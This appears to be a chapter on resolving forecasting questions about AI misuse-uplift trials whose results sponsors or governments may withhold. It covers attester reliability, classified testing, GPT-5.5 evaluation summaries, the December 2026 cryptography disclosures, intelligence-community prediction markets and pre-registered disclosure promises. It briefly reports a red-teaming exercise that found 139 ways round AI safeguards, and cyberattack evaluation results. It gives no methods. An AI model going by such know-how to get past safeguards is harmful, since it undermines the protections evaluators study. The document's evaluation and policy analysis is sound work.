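An attester who can see the counts should seldom be wrong, but she might use the wrong outcome, miss a change to the pass mark, or read an unclear record in the sponsor's favour. Suppose that when the example trial has found a doubling, she reports it 90% of the time, and that when it has not, she wrongly reports one 5% of the time. With the same 30% chance of a doubling as before, 100 trials would come out like this:

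| | Attester reports Yes | Attester reports No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No doubling | 3.5 | 66.5 | 70 |
| Total | 30.5 | 69.5 | 100 |

P(doubling | Yes) = 27 / 30.5 = 0.89

P(doubling | No) = 3 / 69.5 = 0.04

If the platform resolves questions by the evaluator's attestation, it is wrong 6.5 times in 100, compared with 18 times in 100 when it recorded silence as No. That rule also pulled the calibrated forecast down to 0.12. The forecast is now 0.305, almost exactly the true chance of a doubling, so readers can again take it roughly at face value.

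Now suppose that dependence on the sponsor makes her more cautious about bad news, so that she reports only 60% of doublings. Her false alarms stay at 5%. She then misses 12 doublings in 100 trials instead of 3:

P(doubling | No) = 12 / (12 + 66.5) = 0.15

A Yes from the attester is still good evidence, since it puts the probability of a doubling at 0.84. A No is less reliable than before, because the chance that a doubling occurred anyway is now about three and a half times as high. The platform is wrong 15.5 times in 100, hardly better than before it had an attester. The Gujarat auditors caught at most 12% of the violators, even if every plant they reported really was over the limit. An attester with that detection rate would make the exercise pointless, because a No from her would lower the chance of a doubling only from 30% to 28%.

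All these figures assume that she publishes her answer, whether Yes or No. If the sponsor can block only a Yes, withholding depends on the result and distorts the resolution as before.

Pressure mostly makes a No less reliable, so a platform might accept one attester's Yes but ask for a second opinion before resolving a question as No. If two attesters each catch 60% of doublings and make their mistakes independently, a second No lowers the chance of a doubling from 15% to 7%. If they miss the same doublings because both rely on the same sponsor for access, the chance stays at 15%. The second attester is therefore worth paying for only if someone other than the sponsor chooses her.

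## Classified government testing

A government is an obvious candidate to give that second opinion, because its testers do not depend on the developer for their pay and some of them can check a model's advice against classified weapons information that no private evaluator may see. But the law may forbid them to report what they find.

### How classification differs from a company's silence

A company that withholds an uplift result can decide at any time to let its staff discuss it. If a government classifies the result, the people who know it need an official's permission to release it, and they may commit a crime if they release it without permission.

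The main US classification rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The president, the vice president, the heads of certain agencies and officials with delegated authority can classify new information. They must be able to describe how disclosure would damage national security, and the expected damage determines whether the information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It therefore does not normally cover a developer's own laboratory trial, although it could cover the same trial if the developer ran it under a government contract.

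A security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a certain level, but does not entitle her to all of it. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning her official work requires that particular information. Appointing a resolver with a Top Secret clearance wouldn't help a platform, because resolving a public forecasting question is not official work. Intelligence analysts with clearances can forecast secret matters among themselves, but they can't publish the answers.

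The order requires authors to mark which portions of a document are classified, so a Secret report can contain an unclassified sentence. An agency could therefore release a one-line verdict on the example trial for forecasters to use and withhold the rest.

Nuclear weapons information is harder to release. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides otherwise. Lawyers call this "born secret". The rule is meant to cover information whoever produces it, even a physicist who works out a weapon design at home, but courts have never settled how far it can bind private citizens. In 1979 the government won a temporary ban on an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

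This makes tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge unusually hard to report. Even marking a model's answers can create secrets, because an attacker who saw the marks would learn which answers are right. For the same reason, the US Department of Energy tells people with clearances not to comment on the accuracy of weapons information that is already public.

Waiting for declassification is rarely practical. The official who classifies something also sets a date for its declassification, normally within 10 years but up to 25 if it is especially sensitive. Most historically valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years. However, agencies can exempt information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and the rule does not cover born-secret nuclear data. If an agency ran the example trial and classified the result in October 2027, a 10-year term would end in October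 2037 and the 25-year rule would apply at the end of 2052.

Anyone can ask for a record sooner. The US Freedom of Information Act gives agencies 20 working days to reply, but it exempts properly classified information, and an agency may refuse even to confirm that a record exists. A requester can instead ask the agency to review whether the record should stay classified. That review should take no more than a year, but both routes often take several years for sensitive records. British public bodies also have 20 working days to reply, but the UK's information law exempts anything that comes from the intelligence agencies.

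### Who tests models, and what changed in 2026

The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a civilian organization within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gets access to models through agreements with developers. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the government's science department and also relies on developers' cooperation.

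The government's expertise on nuclear weapons is in the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US stockpile. It began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. That figure would resolve a question about the filter, but not one about how much the models knew about nuclear weapons or whether they could have helped anyone build one.

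Secret testing expanded in 2026. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), so testers can use secret questions and answers. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that they were continuing under updated terms.

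By August the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had taken a key role in a new voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The same month, Tucker (2026) described in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* safety measures that the White House and the companies were working out in secret. A resolver may therefore know that a testing programme exists but not whether a particular model went through it, which makes the lack of a result hard to interpret.

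Even the name of the testing body can complicate resolution. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) misspelled CAISI as "CAISSI". A question that names a government body as its resolution source should also cover that body under a new name, or a successor.

### Government verdicts on GPT-5.5

Most government findings reach the public in a few lines of a developer's own report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) summarises tests by both institutes. Each institute had access to a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another that refused fewer requests.

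CAISI and other parts of the US government examined whether the model could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reports that the testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in such capabilities over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. This wording does not rule out a large increase in one narrow skill. OpenAI is also comparing the model with another AI model, so its statement would still be true if both gave experts dangerous help.

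In US government testing for cyberattack ability, GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking puzzles and on a test of finding software flaws. Specialists who questioned the model saw a marginal increase in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI gives no scores for these results.

It does give scores for the British tests. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts (margin of error ±12.9 percentage points), compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4 (±19.8 points). GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 failed on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI noted that the model kept improving as it was allowed to generate more text, up to the test's limit, so a failure may partly reflect that limit.

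These passages would settle some questions about GPT-5.5 and not others:

| Question | Answer from the system card |
|---|---|
| Did US testing indicate a broad increase in biological capability over GPT-5? | No |
| Does the model help biology experts more than the internet does? | Unresolved, because the comparison was with another model |
| Does it at least double novices' success in a laboratory? | Unresolved, because no novices took part |
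| Did it beat earlier GPT models on the US test of finding software flaws? | Yes |
| Did it beat them by at least ten points? | Unresolved, because there are no scores |
| Did it complete one of the British network simulations? | Yes, once in ten attempts |
| Did it get the highest score UK AISI had recorded on expert-level tasks? | Yes with five attempts per task, No with one |

OpenAI wrote these summaries, so a resolver has to trust its account of what the governments found. The last row shows why a question should specify the number of attempts. With a single attempt per task, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% and came second.

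Governments do not always keep alarming results secret, and UK AISI publishes some of its own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure. That finding could not resolve the example question, which requires people to carry out the work. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported another unwelcome result, that two models had solved the hardest hacking simulation UK AISI had built.

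Guidance from Canada suggests what a short government verdict should contain. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry for an international network of government testers, asks evaluators to be as open as they safely can. They should at least report:

- what the test was meant to find out
- how they ran it
- which model they tested and with what settings
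- how uncertain the results are and how far they apply
- any conflicts of interest

The US biology passage covers the purpose of the test and the model versions, but includes almost nothing on method and no measure of uncertainty. The British cyber passage is much more complete.

ISED would let evaluators withhold dangerous test material, methods of bypassing safeguards, and questions that could leak into a model's training data. It would share more with trusted governments and the developer, much as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do. But it says the details that are unsafe to publish typically concern a test's design, and it does not list the overall result among them. An agency following this advice could keep every question and transcript from the example trial secret and still publish the two completion rates.

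### A finished report that never appeared

An agency can withhold a report from the public without classifying it. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The participants found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. The organisers completed a report on the exercise but did not publish it.

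The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises reporting by WIRED. Several people familiar with the matter said officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. One participant suspected the reason was hostility to diversity programmes, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

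These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, so the motive is not certain. But none of them gives the danger of publishing the findings as the reason, although outsiders would readily have believed that explanation for a report containing 139 ways around safeguards. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but it does not stop them from leaving an unclassified report unpublished.

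Political withholding changes what a forecaster should infer from silence. In the earlier calculation, the sponsor published 40% of doublings and 90% of null results, and silence raised the probability of a doubling from 30% to 72%. Suppose that politics now stops half of all reports, whatever they found, and that the sponsor treats the rest as before. In 100 trials, 62.5 sponsors would on average stay silent, and 24 of them would have found a doubling:

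P(doubling | silence) = 24 / 62.5 = 0.38

Silence is now a much weaker warning, and the choice of default rule matters more. If silence resolves No, the calibrated forecast falls from 12% to 6%, because the public now learns of only 6 doublings per 100 trials. If silence voids the question, the forecast stays at 16%, because withholding results for political reasons removes the same proportion of Yes and No results. Voiding is therefore the safer default for a government trial that officials might shelve for unrelated reasons.

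### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, two governments confirmed a dangerous AI-related discovery in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments private online. They did not reveal what the discovery was.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports two US government statements from 2 December. In one, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this second statement as describing a "significant threat" from the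 discoveries together with quantum computing. A question about whether the US government considered the threat serious could have resolved either way, depending on which statement the resolver used and whether they took "serious" to mean "significant" or "immediate and widespread".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further the next day, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said that it affected algorithms in current use but would not name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

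On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

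Suppose that a platform had opened two questions on the evening of 2 December. The first asks:

> Will Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publicly confirm by 31 December 2026 that a new discovery affecting cryptographic algorithms in current use is valid, whether or not it names the algorithms?

Whitehouse's statement resolves this Yes. It covers every part of the wording, and the final clause means that the missing name does not matter.

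The second question concerns P-256, a cryptographic standard in use across much of the internet. A P-256 private key is a secret number that an attacker should not be able to work out:

> By 31 December 2026, will Anthropic or OpenAI have found a way to recover P-256 private keys on ordinary computers with at least a thousand times less work than the best attack published by 1 December 2026?

A clairvoyant could answer this question, and some people at the two companies presumably could too. But as of 5 December, no official statement has mentioned P-256 or specified how much easier any attack has become. If that does not change, the resolver can only apply her default rule.

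A forecaster would have plenty of rumours to work from, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred an attack on similar standards from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had received a briefing but could not give all the details. These clues might reasonably lead a forecaster to say 80%, and resolving the question No by default would then penalise her even if the clues were right.

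A hurried resolver might also confuse two findings. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against the post-quantum standards. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in those standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian points out that this appears to refer to the published work, not the secret discoveries. The statement would be poor evidence about P-256 in any case, since P-256 is not one of the post-quantum standards.

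The official statements are not independent checks, even though they agree. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and the companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Still, a mathematician with the details of an attack can check it herself, while an official reading the records of a laboratory trial has to trust that they are genuine. "Valid" is therefore stronger evidence here than it would be for an uplift trial, provided that the NCSC's experts examined the mathematics. Whitehouse has not publicly explained how they checked it.

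The governments also had a reason to speak publicly that they might not have after an uplift trial. Thousands of organisations had to replace their cryptography, and they were unlikely to hurry without being told why. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes officials trying to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. If a classified trial found that a model doubled novices' success in the laboratory, the government might need to tell only the developer and a few agencies, which it could do privately.

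Some narrower questions would remain open despite the confirmations. The companies said their researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, which does not show how much of the work the models did alone. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of it, and only people with access to classified information can say. The companies dated the discoveries only to "recent months", so a question about whether they had found a weakness by 1 October could not resolve either. The example question has the same problem, because if an agency confirmed a doubling but kept the date of the trial secret, the resolver could not tell whether the trial had met the deadline.

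## Prediction markets inside the intelligence community

For about ten years, US intelligence agencies ran the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) for officials with security clearances. It is the nearest precedent for letting officials forecast classified uplift results. Much about it remains classified, but researchers have published enough to show how it worked and why it closed.

### How the market worked

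The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the market in 2010 with an office under the Director of National Intelligence. It ran on the agencies' classified network. According to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join. Thousands did, and several hundred took part regularly.

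Traders in the intelligence community's prediction markets used points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, explain that the agencies avoided real money to prevent conflicts of interest. Money would also have been politically awkward. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency had quickly dropped a planned market in geopolitical events after people objected to betting on national security. Suppose a share pays 1 point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.60 implies a probability of about 60%. A trader who believes the probability is 75% expects to gain 0.15 points on each share she buys, and her purchases push the price up.

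The questions were narrow. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) gives an invented example, meant to resemble the real ones, about whether two groups in an unnamed country will have a "lethal confrontation" before 1 January 2014. The term means at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least 10 on each side.

The market's administrators also resolved its questions. They usually named the BBC, Reuters and The Economist as resolution sources, or at least two independent "products or reports". Intelligence agencies call a written analysis a product, so classified reports could presumably count. The administrators could also use other sources, provided these did not contradict the news outlets or several classified products. In a serious dispute, they could consult outside experts or void the question.

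The published studies do not report how many questions only classified evidence could settle, but the number may have been small. A tournament for members of the public also ran 139 of the market's questions in 2013 and 2014, so ordinary news was probably enough to resolve them. Stastny and Lehner wrote 105 questions for their own study, and the administrators resolved all but two.

As far as outsiders can tell, the market mostly produced secret forecasts of public events. Its record therefore provides little evidence about how well officials would resolve a question like the uplift example, which could have public forecasts and a secret outcome.

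### The market against written analysis

Stastny and Lehner tested whether the market was more accurate than the agencies' own reports. Lehner worked at IARPA, so this was not an outside evaluation. They chose 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each written by analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on the topic.

The reports gave forecasts in words, such as "moderate confidence" that a country would be at greater risk of violence. The researchers turned such passages into 99 usable questions. They defined the terms precisely in 71 and kept the reports' vague language in the other 28. Government reviewers who took no part in the market checked the wording before the administrators opened the questions for trading.

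To compare a phrase with a price, the researchers needed to turn the phrase into a number. They recruited five experienced analysts as readers. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities:

- her own forecast before reading the report
- the forecast that the report seemed to imply
- what the report implied in light of later events
- her own forecast after reading it

The second number is the imputed probability, which stands in for the report's forecast. Most questions had two or three readers, and 16 had only one.

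The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. If the market gave an event 80%, the report implied 70%, and the event happened, the errors would be 0.20 and 0.30. Across the 99 questions, the average error was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the probabilities imputed to the reports.

Part of this gap could reflect fresher news, because the questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports were published. But the readers accounted for later events in their third set of numbers, which still had an average error of 0.394. The market's advantage was also smaller after longer delays, when fresh news should have helped it most. Stastny and Lehner concluded that newer information explained at most part of the gap.

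Neither set of forecasts was well calibrated. Four of the 15 events that the market put at roughly 70% happened, as did eight of the 24 that the reports put at roughly 70%.

### Mandel's reanalysis

David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, argued in 2019 that the study had not really measured the reports. Readers wrote down their own forecasts right before estimating what each report implied, and Mandel thought it psychologically implausible that they could set those forecasts aside, especially when the report was vague. The reports did leave room for interpretation, since on 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

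Stastny and Lehner had checked for this problem. A reader's own forecast and her imputed forecast fell on the same side of the average imputed forecast in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They judged the effect small.

Mandel used their data to calculate the correlation between the readers' own forecasts and their imputed forecasts directly. It was 0.52, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. He also found a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, between each reader's average accuracy on the two tasks. Readers who forecast more accurately themselves also seemed to find more accurate forecasts in the reports. That figure is fragile because there were only five readers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they interpreted the reports neutrally.

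He also scored the five readers' own forecasts, which they made working alone. Before they read any reports, their average Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.252 for what they thought the reports implied. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and after reading the reports they did marginally better than the market.

Mandel's criticism is convincing, but it does not show that the reports were as good as the market, because nobody knows what probabilities the analysts who wrote them would have given. He proposed a cleaner experiment in which some analysts answer a set of questions in their usual way while others trade on the same questions. The experiment would still need careful design, because traders choose their questions and update whenever they like, while analysts usually answer the questions their managers assign.

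### The comparison with public forecasters

A better-known comparison appears to show amateurs forecasting better than intelligence analysts. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA paid several research teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited members of the public and won. Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of the classified market on the 139 questions posed to both.

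Each forecast was scored daily, and the scores were averaged for each question and then across questions. The intelligence community's prediction market scored about 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project about 0.15, where lower is better, so the project's error was about 35% smaller.

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius had already written that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepted messages. Fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed by then, so his figure probably came from somewhere else. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have since explained that they have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also don't know which 139 of the tournament's 161 questions that year appeared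 on the market.

The two groups also forecast in different ways. The project's members submitted probabilities, which an algorithm combined, giving more weight to people with good records. The officials' forecast was a market price. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the forecasts were combined, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the forecasters' skill.

The following year, Good Judgment ran a market for superforecasters and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between it and the algorithm, which makes the method look less important. But those traders had been chosen for their accurate forecasts, while the officials were volunteers in a market that may have had too little trading. A method that works well for superforecasters can still work badly for officials.

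A trader with a clearance did not necessarily know a relevant secret. Someone who studied the Horn of Africa might have traded on the price of the rouble as a break from work. The questions also had to suit a public tournament, so secrets may rarely have helped. But in a market on an uplift trial, the secret could be the result itself, and an official who had read it would forecast better than any outsider.

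### Why a poll may suit secret work better

A market needs people to trade with one another, and security rules keep most potential traders out. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that published the paper by Ciocca and colleagues, argued in 2021 that this makes markets especially hard to run in classified settings. An operator can use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, but must decide how strongly each trade should move the price. A common formula is

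price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold, and b is a number that the operator chooses. In a new market the price is 50%. If b is 100, a trader who buys 50 Yes shares moves it to 62%. If b is 20, the same purchase moves it to 92%. With hundreds of traders, others would soon correct a mistake. With a dozen, one overconfident person could set the price for weeks, while a setting that prevents this would also make the price slow to reflect what somebody has learned.

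Ciocca and colleagues add that markets can reward good timing more than accuracy. One of their interviewees recalled "a fair amount of gaming" in the classified version. The researchers recommend a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities directly. A poll can run with five participants and records each person's forecast, so the organisers can score everyone.

### Why the market closed

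The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it.

No agency wanted to run the prediction market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the intelligence community as a whole, took it over for a while and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job, and the funding expired in 2020.

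Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could outlive the research stage, and sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied. Some people named more than one:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as a lack of career incentives for analysts | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
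| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency about the method | 8% |

One interviewee thought few important decisions depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Another suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. A former analyst had assumed the market was for colleagues who "did not have an actual job". Several said that a request for the forecasts from a senior official would have solved much of the problem, because it would have given analysts a reason to cite them.

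The interviewees all knew something about the forecasting projects, so they may not be typical. The percentages reflect their opinions about causes. But their answers fit a wider pattern. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, observe that US intelligence agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report that many people in the agencies resist such measurement and prefer critical review.

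### Cosmic Bazaar and the American successors

In April 2020 the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a prediction poll for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and intelligence staff. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) lists a possible invasion of Taiwan and the spread of covid among its subjects. Forecasters must rely on public information, and because the site is unclassified, they can log in from home. The site ranks them by accuracy. They take part anonymously, so a junior official can disagree with an ambassador.

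A team in the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for British ministers, runs the forecasting site Cosmic Bazaar. The site had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries in February 2023, when the American forecasting programme INFER announced a joint project with it (INFER, 2023). The two programmes planned to post identical questions, including some on artificial intelligence, and compare the answers.

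INFER had opened to the public a year earlier as the first of three planned platforms. The other two were for federal agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, urged the intelligence director's office to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting and suggested the RAND initiative as one possible partner. The word "resume" implies that the office had no substantial programme of its own by then.

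Cosmic Bazaar's growth suggests that an open poll can attract officials, but such a poll cannot resolve a question about a classified trial. Of the 18 people who gave Samotin and colleagues an opinion, nine wanted future platforms to be entirely unclassified, six wanted a mix of classified and unclassified platforms, and three wanted only classified ones. For uplift, a mix makes sense, because people can forecast in public even if only a few officials can see the results.

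### A closed tournament on uplift

Suppose that a government agency runs a series of classified trials, each comparing novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet. Before each trial starts, a group of officials with the right clearances states the probability that it will find a doubling. The agency would have to make this part of their official work, since a clearance alone does not entitle them to the results. It locks the forecasts, and when the trial ends, a resolver inside the agency enters Yes or No. After 40 trials the agency publishes this table and nothing else:

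| Group's forecast | Average forecast | Trials | Trials that found a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 10% | 14 | 1 |
| 20% to 39% | 30% | 12 | 4 |
| 40% to 59% | 50% | 8 | 3 |
| 60% or above | 75% | 6 | 4 |

There is a precedent for releasing this sort of summary. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) describes a study by Mandel and Alan Barnes of two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that advised government leaders on the Middle East and Africa. Barnes had worked at the secretariat. A larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), scored 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports. The forecasts were very well calibrated, though too cautious.

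#### What outsiders could learn

In the invented table, 12 of the 40 trials, or 30%, found a doubling. This overall rate may be more useful than the calibration figures. In the earlier example of a selective sponsor, only 16% of the published results were doublings, although the true rate was 30%. Because the agency's table also counts the unpublished trials, it would correct that bias without identifying any of them.

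Outsiders would also learn how far to trust the officials' forecasts. If the agency later released a 75% forecast from them for a new trial, a public forecaster could reasonably move towards it. A platform still could not resolve the example question, because the table does not show which 12 trials found a doubling, and a forecast of 75% is neither a Yes nor a No.

The agency could help public forecasters more directly by scoring them too. A public platform would collect forecasts on all 40 questions, and the agency would return each person's average Brier score, suitably rounded. It would have to average over many trials, because a score on one question reveals its answer. Someone who said 80% and scored 0.04 would know that the trial had found a doubling. Average scores would give outsiders some of the feedback they lack when the agency publishes nothing. But the public questions would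 have to describe the trials without revealing anything secret. That may be possible for a harmless laboratory workflow but impossible for a test of nuclear knowledge.

#### What they would have to trust

Nobody outside could check that the resolver had entered the right answers or counted every trial. If the agency dropped the one doubling in the first row, forecasts that averaged 10% would appear never to have missed a doubling.

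Outsiders would also have to believe that the forecasters did not already know the results, which could spread among the few people with access to the secret trials. Locking the forecasts before each trial begins would remove most of this risk, though outsiders would need to trust the agency's account of the dates.

Good calibration can also conceal a lack of skill. A group that said 30% for every trial would be perfectly calibrated here but would tell officials nothing about which models were most dangerous. Its Brier score would be 0.21. If every forecast equalled the average for its row, the group in the table would score about 0.175, which is only modestly better. The agency should therefore publish the Brier score alongside the calibration figures.

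Releasing each probability and outcome with the name of the trial removed would be better still. Mandel could find the problem in Stastny and Lehner's study only because he had their individual data, not just two average errors. IARPA (2017) released millions of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts for anyone to analyse. With only 40 trials, an agency might fear that somebody could match the anonymous entries to particular models, and would have to judge whether the extra scrutiny was worth that risk.

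#### The shortage of trials

In the last row of the table, four of six trials found a doubling, close to the average forecast of 75%. But if the true rate for such trials were only 50%, at least four of six would still find a doubling about 34% of the time. To estimate a true rate of 75% to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the agency would need around 72 trials in that row alone. Smaller samples cannot distinguish a good group from a fairly good one, but they can expose gross errors, as when the classified market gave 15 events about a 70% chance and only four happened.

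Even 40 trials is very optimistic, given how much time and money Active Site needed for one. Trials of the same model would also tend to succeed or fail together, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated trials.

Recruiting more forecasters does not solve this, because 50 people forecasting one trial still share one outcome. Having too few is a separate problem, because a small group's score depends heavily on who is in it. The five readers in Stastny and Lehner's study had average Brier scores from 0.145 to 0.362. If two people changed jobs, last year's calibration figures might be of little use for judging this year's group.

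An agency could get more questions by asking about benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, which are cheaper and quicker to run. But officials who predict benchmark scores well may still misjudge what novices will do in a laboratory. The agency should report results for the two kinds of question separately, even though that makes each sample smaller.

The history of the ICPM suggests that the tournament would also need a permanent owner and a senior official who wanted the forecasts, perhaps to decide which models to test next. That official might welcome good calibration figures and withhold bad ones. Outsiders would then see only the successful tournaments, unless the agency had promised at the start to publish the table regardless of the results.

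## Promises to disclose made before the result is known

A disclosure commitment is a promise, made before the result is known, to publish a stated minimum whatever the result. In the running example, selective publication lowered the calibrated forecast from 0.30 to 0.12 when silence resolved the question as No. Suppose instead that the sponsor promises in June 2027, before any novice enters the laboratory, to publish a one-line verdict in December, and keeps its promise. The resolver then learns the true answer whatever the trial finds, and the calibrated forecast returns to 0.30. The sponsor can still withhold the transcripts, the protocol and even the completion rates.

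The same promise would be worth much less in November, when the sponsor already has the counts, because a sponsor with a null result would be more willing to make it. Some selection is possible even in June, since a sponsor that expects a doubling, perhaps because of a private pilot, can refuse to make the promise or cancel the trial. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that trials with a promise resemble trials without one. A strict duty to publish could also lead developers to run fewer trials.

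### What the promise should contain

For the example trial, the sponsor could post this on a public register before the first participant starts:

> From July to October 2027 we will run a randomised trial comparing novices given Model X with novices given only the internet. The primary outcome is the share of each group that completes the whole stand-in workflow. We will include everyone we randomise and count anyone who leaves early as not completing. A doubling means that the Model X group's share is at least twice the other group's and that at least one person in the Model X group completes. By 15 December 2027 we will publish either "The trial found a doubling" or "The trial did not find a doubling". If we stop the trial early, we will announce that by the same date and explain why. Our safety board has cleared both result statements for publication, and only the board can withdraw that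 clearance. If it does, we will announce the withdrawal by 15 December, state what kind of harm the board fears, and give a date for a new decision.

The resolver can learn from the entry that a trial exists and when to expect an answer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, commissioned by UK AISI, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. A public entry at the start of a trial that long can give a platform time to open a question and forecasters months to work on it.

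A promise that names the outcome and the threshold stops the sponsor from making a vaguer statement later. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes a finding from the institute's internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. A single success could make that true, and the phrase gives no completion rate to compare with a threshold.

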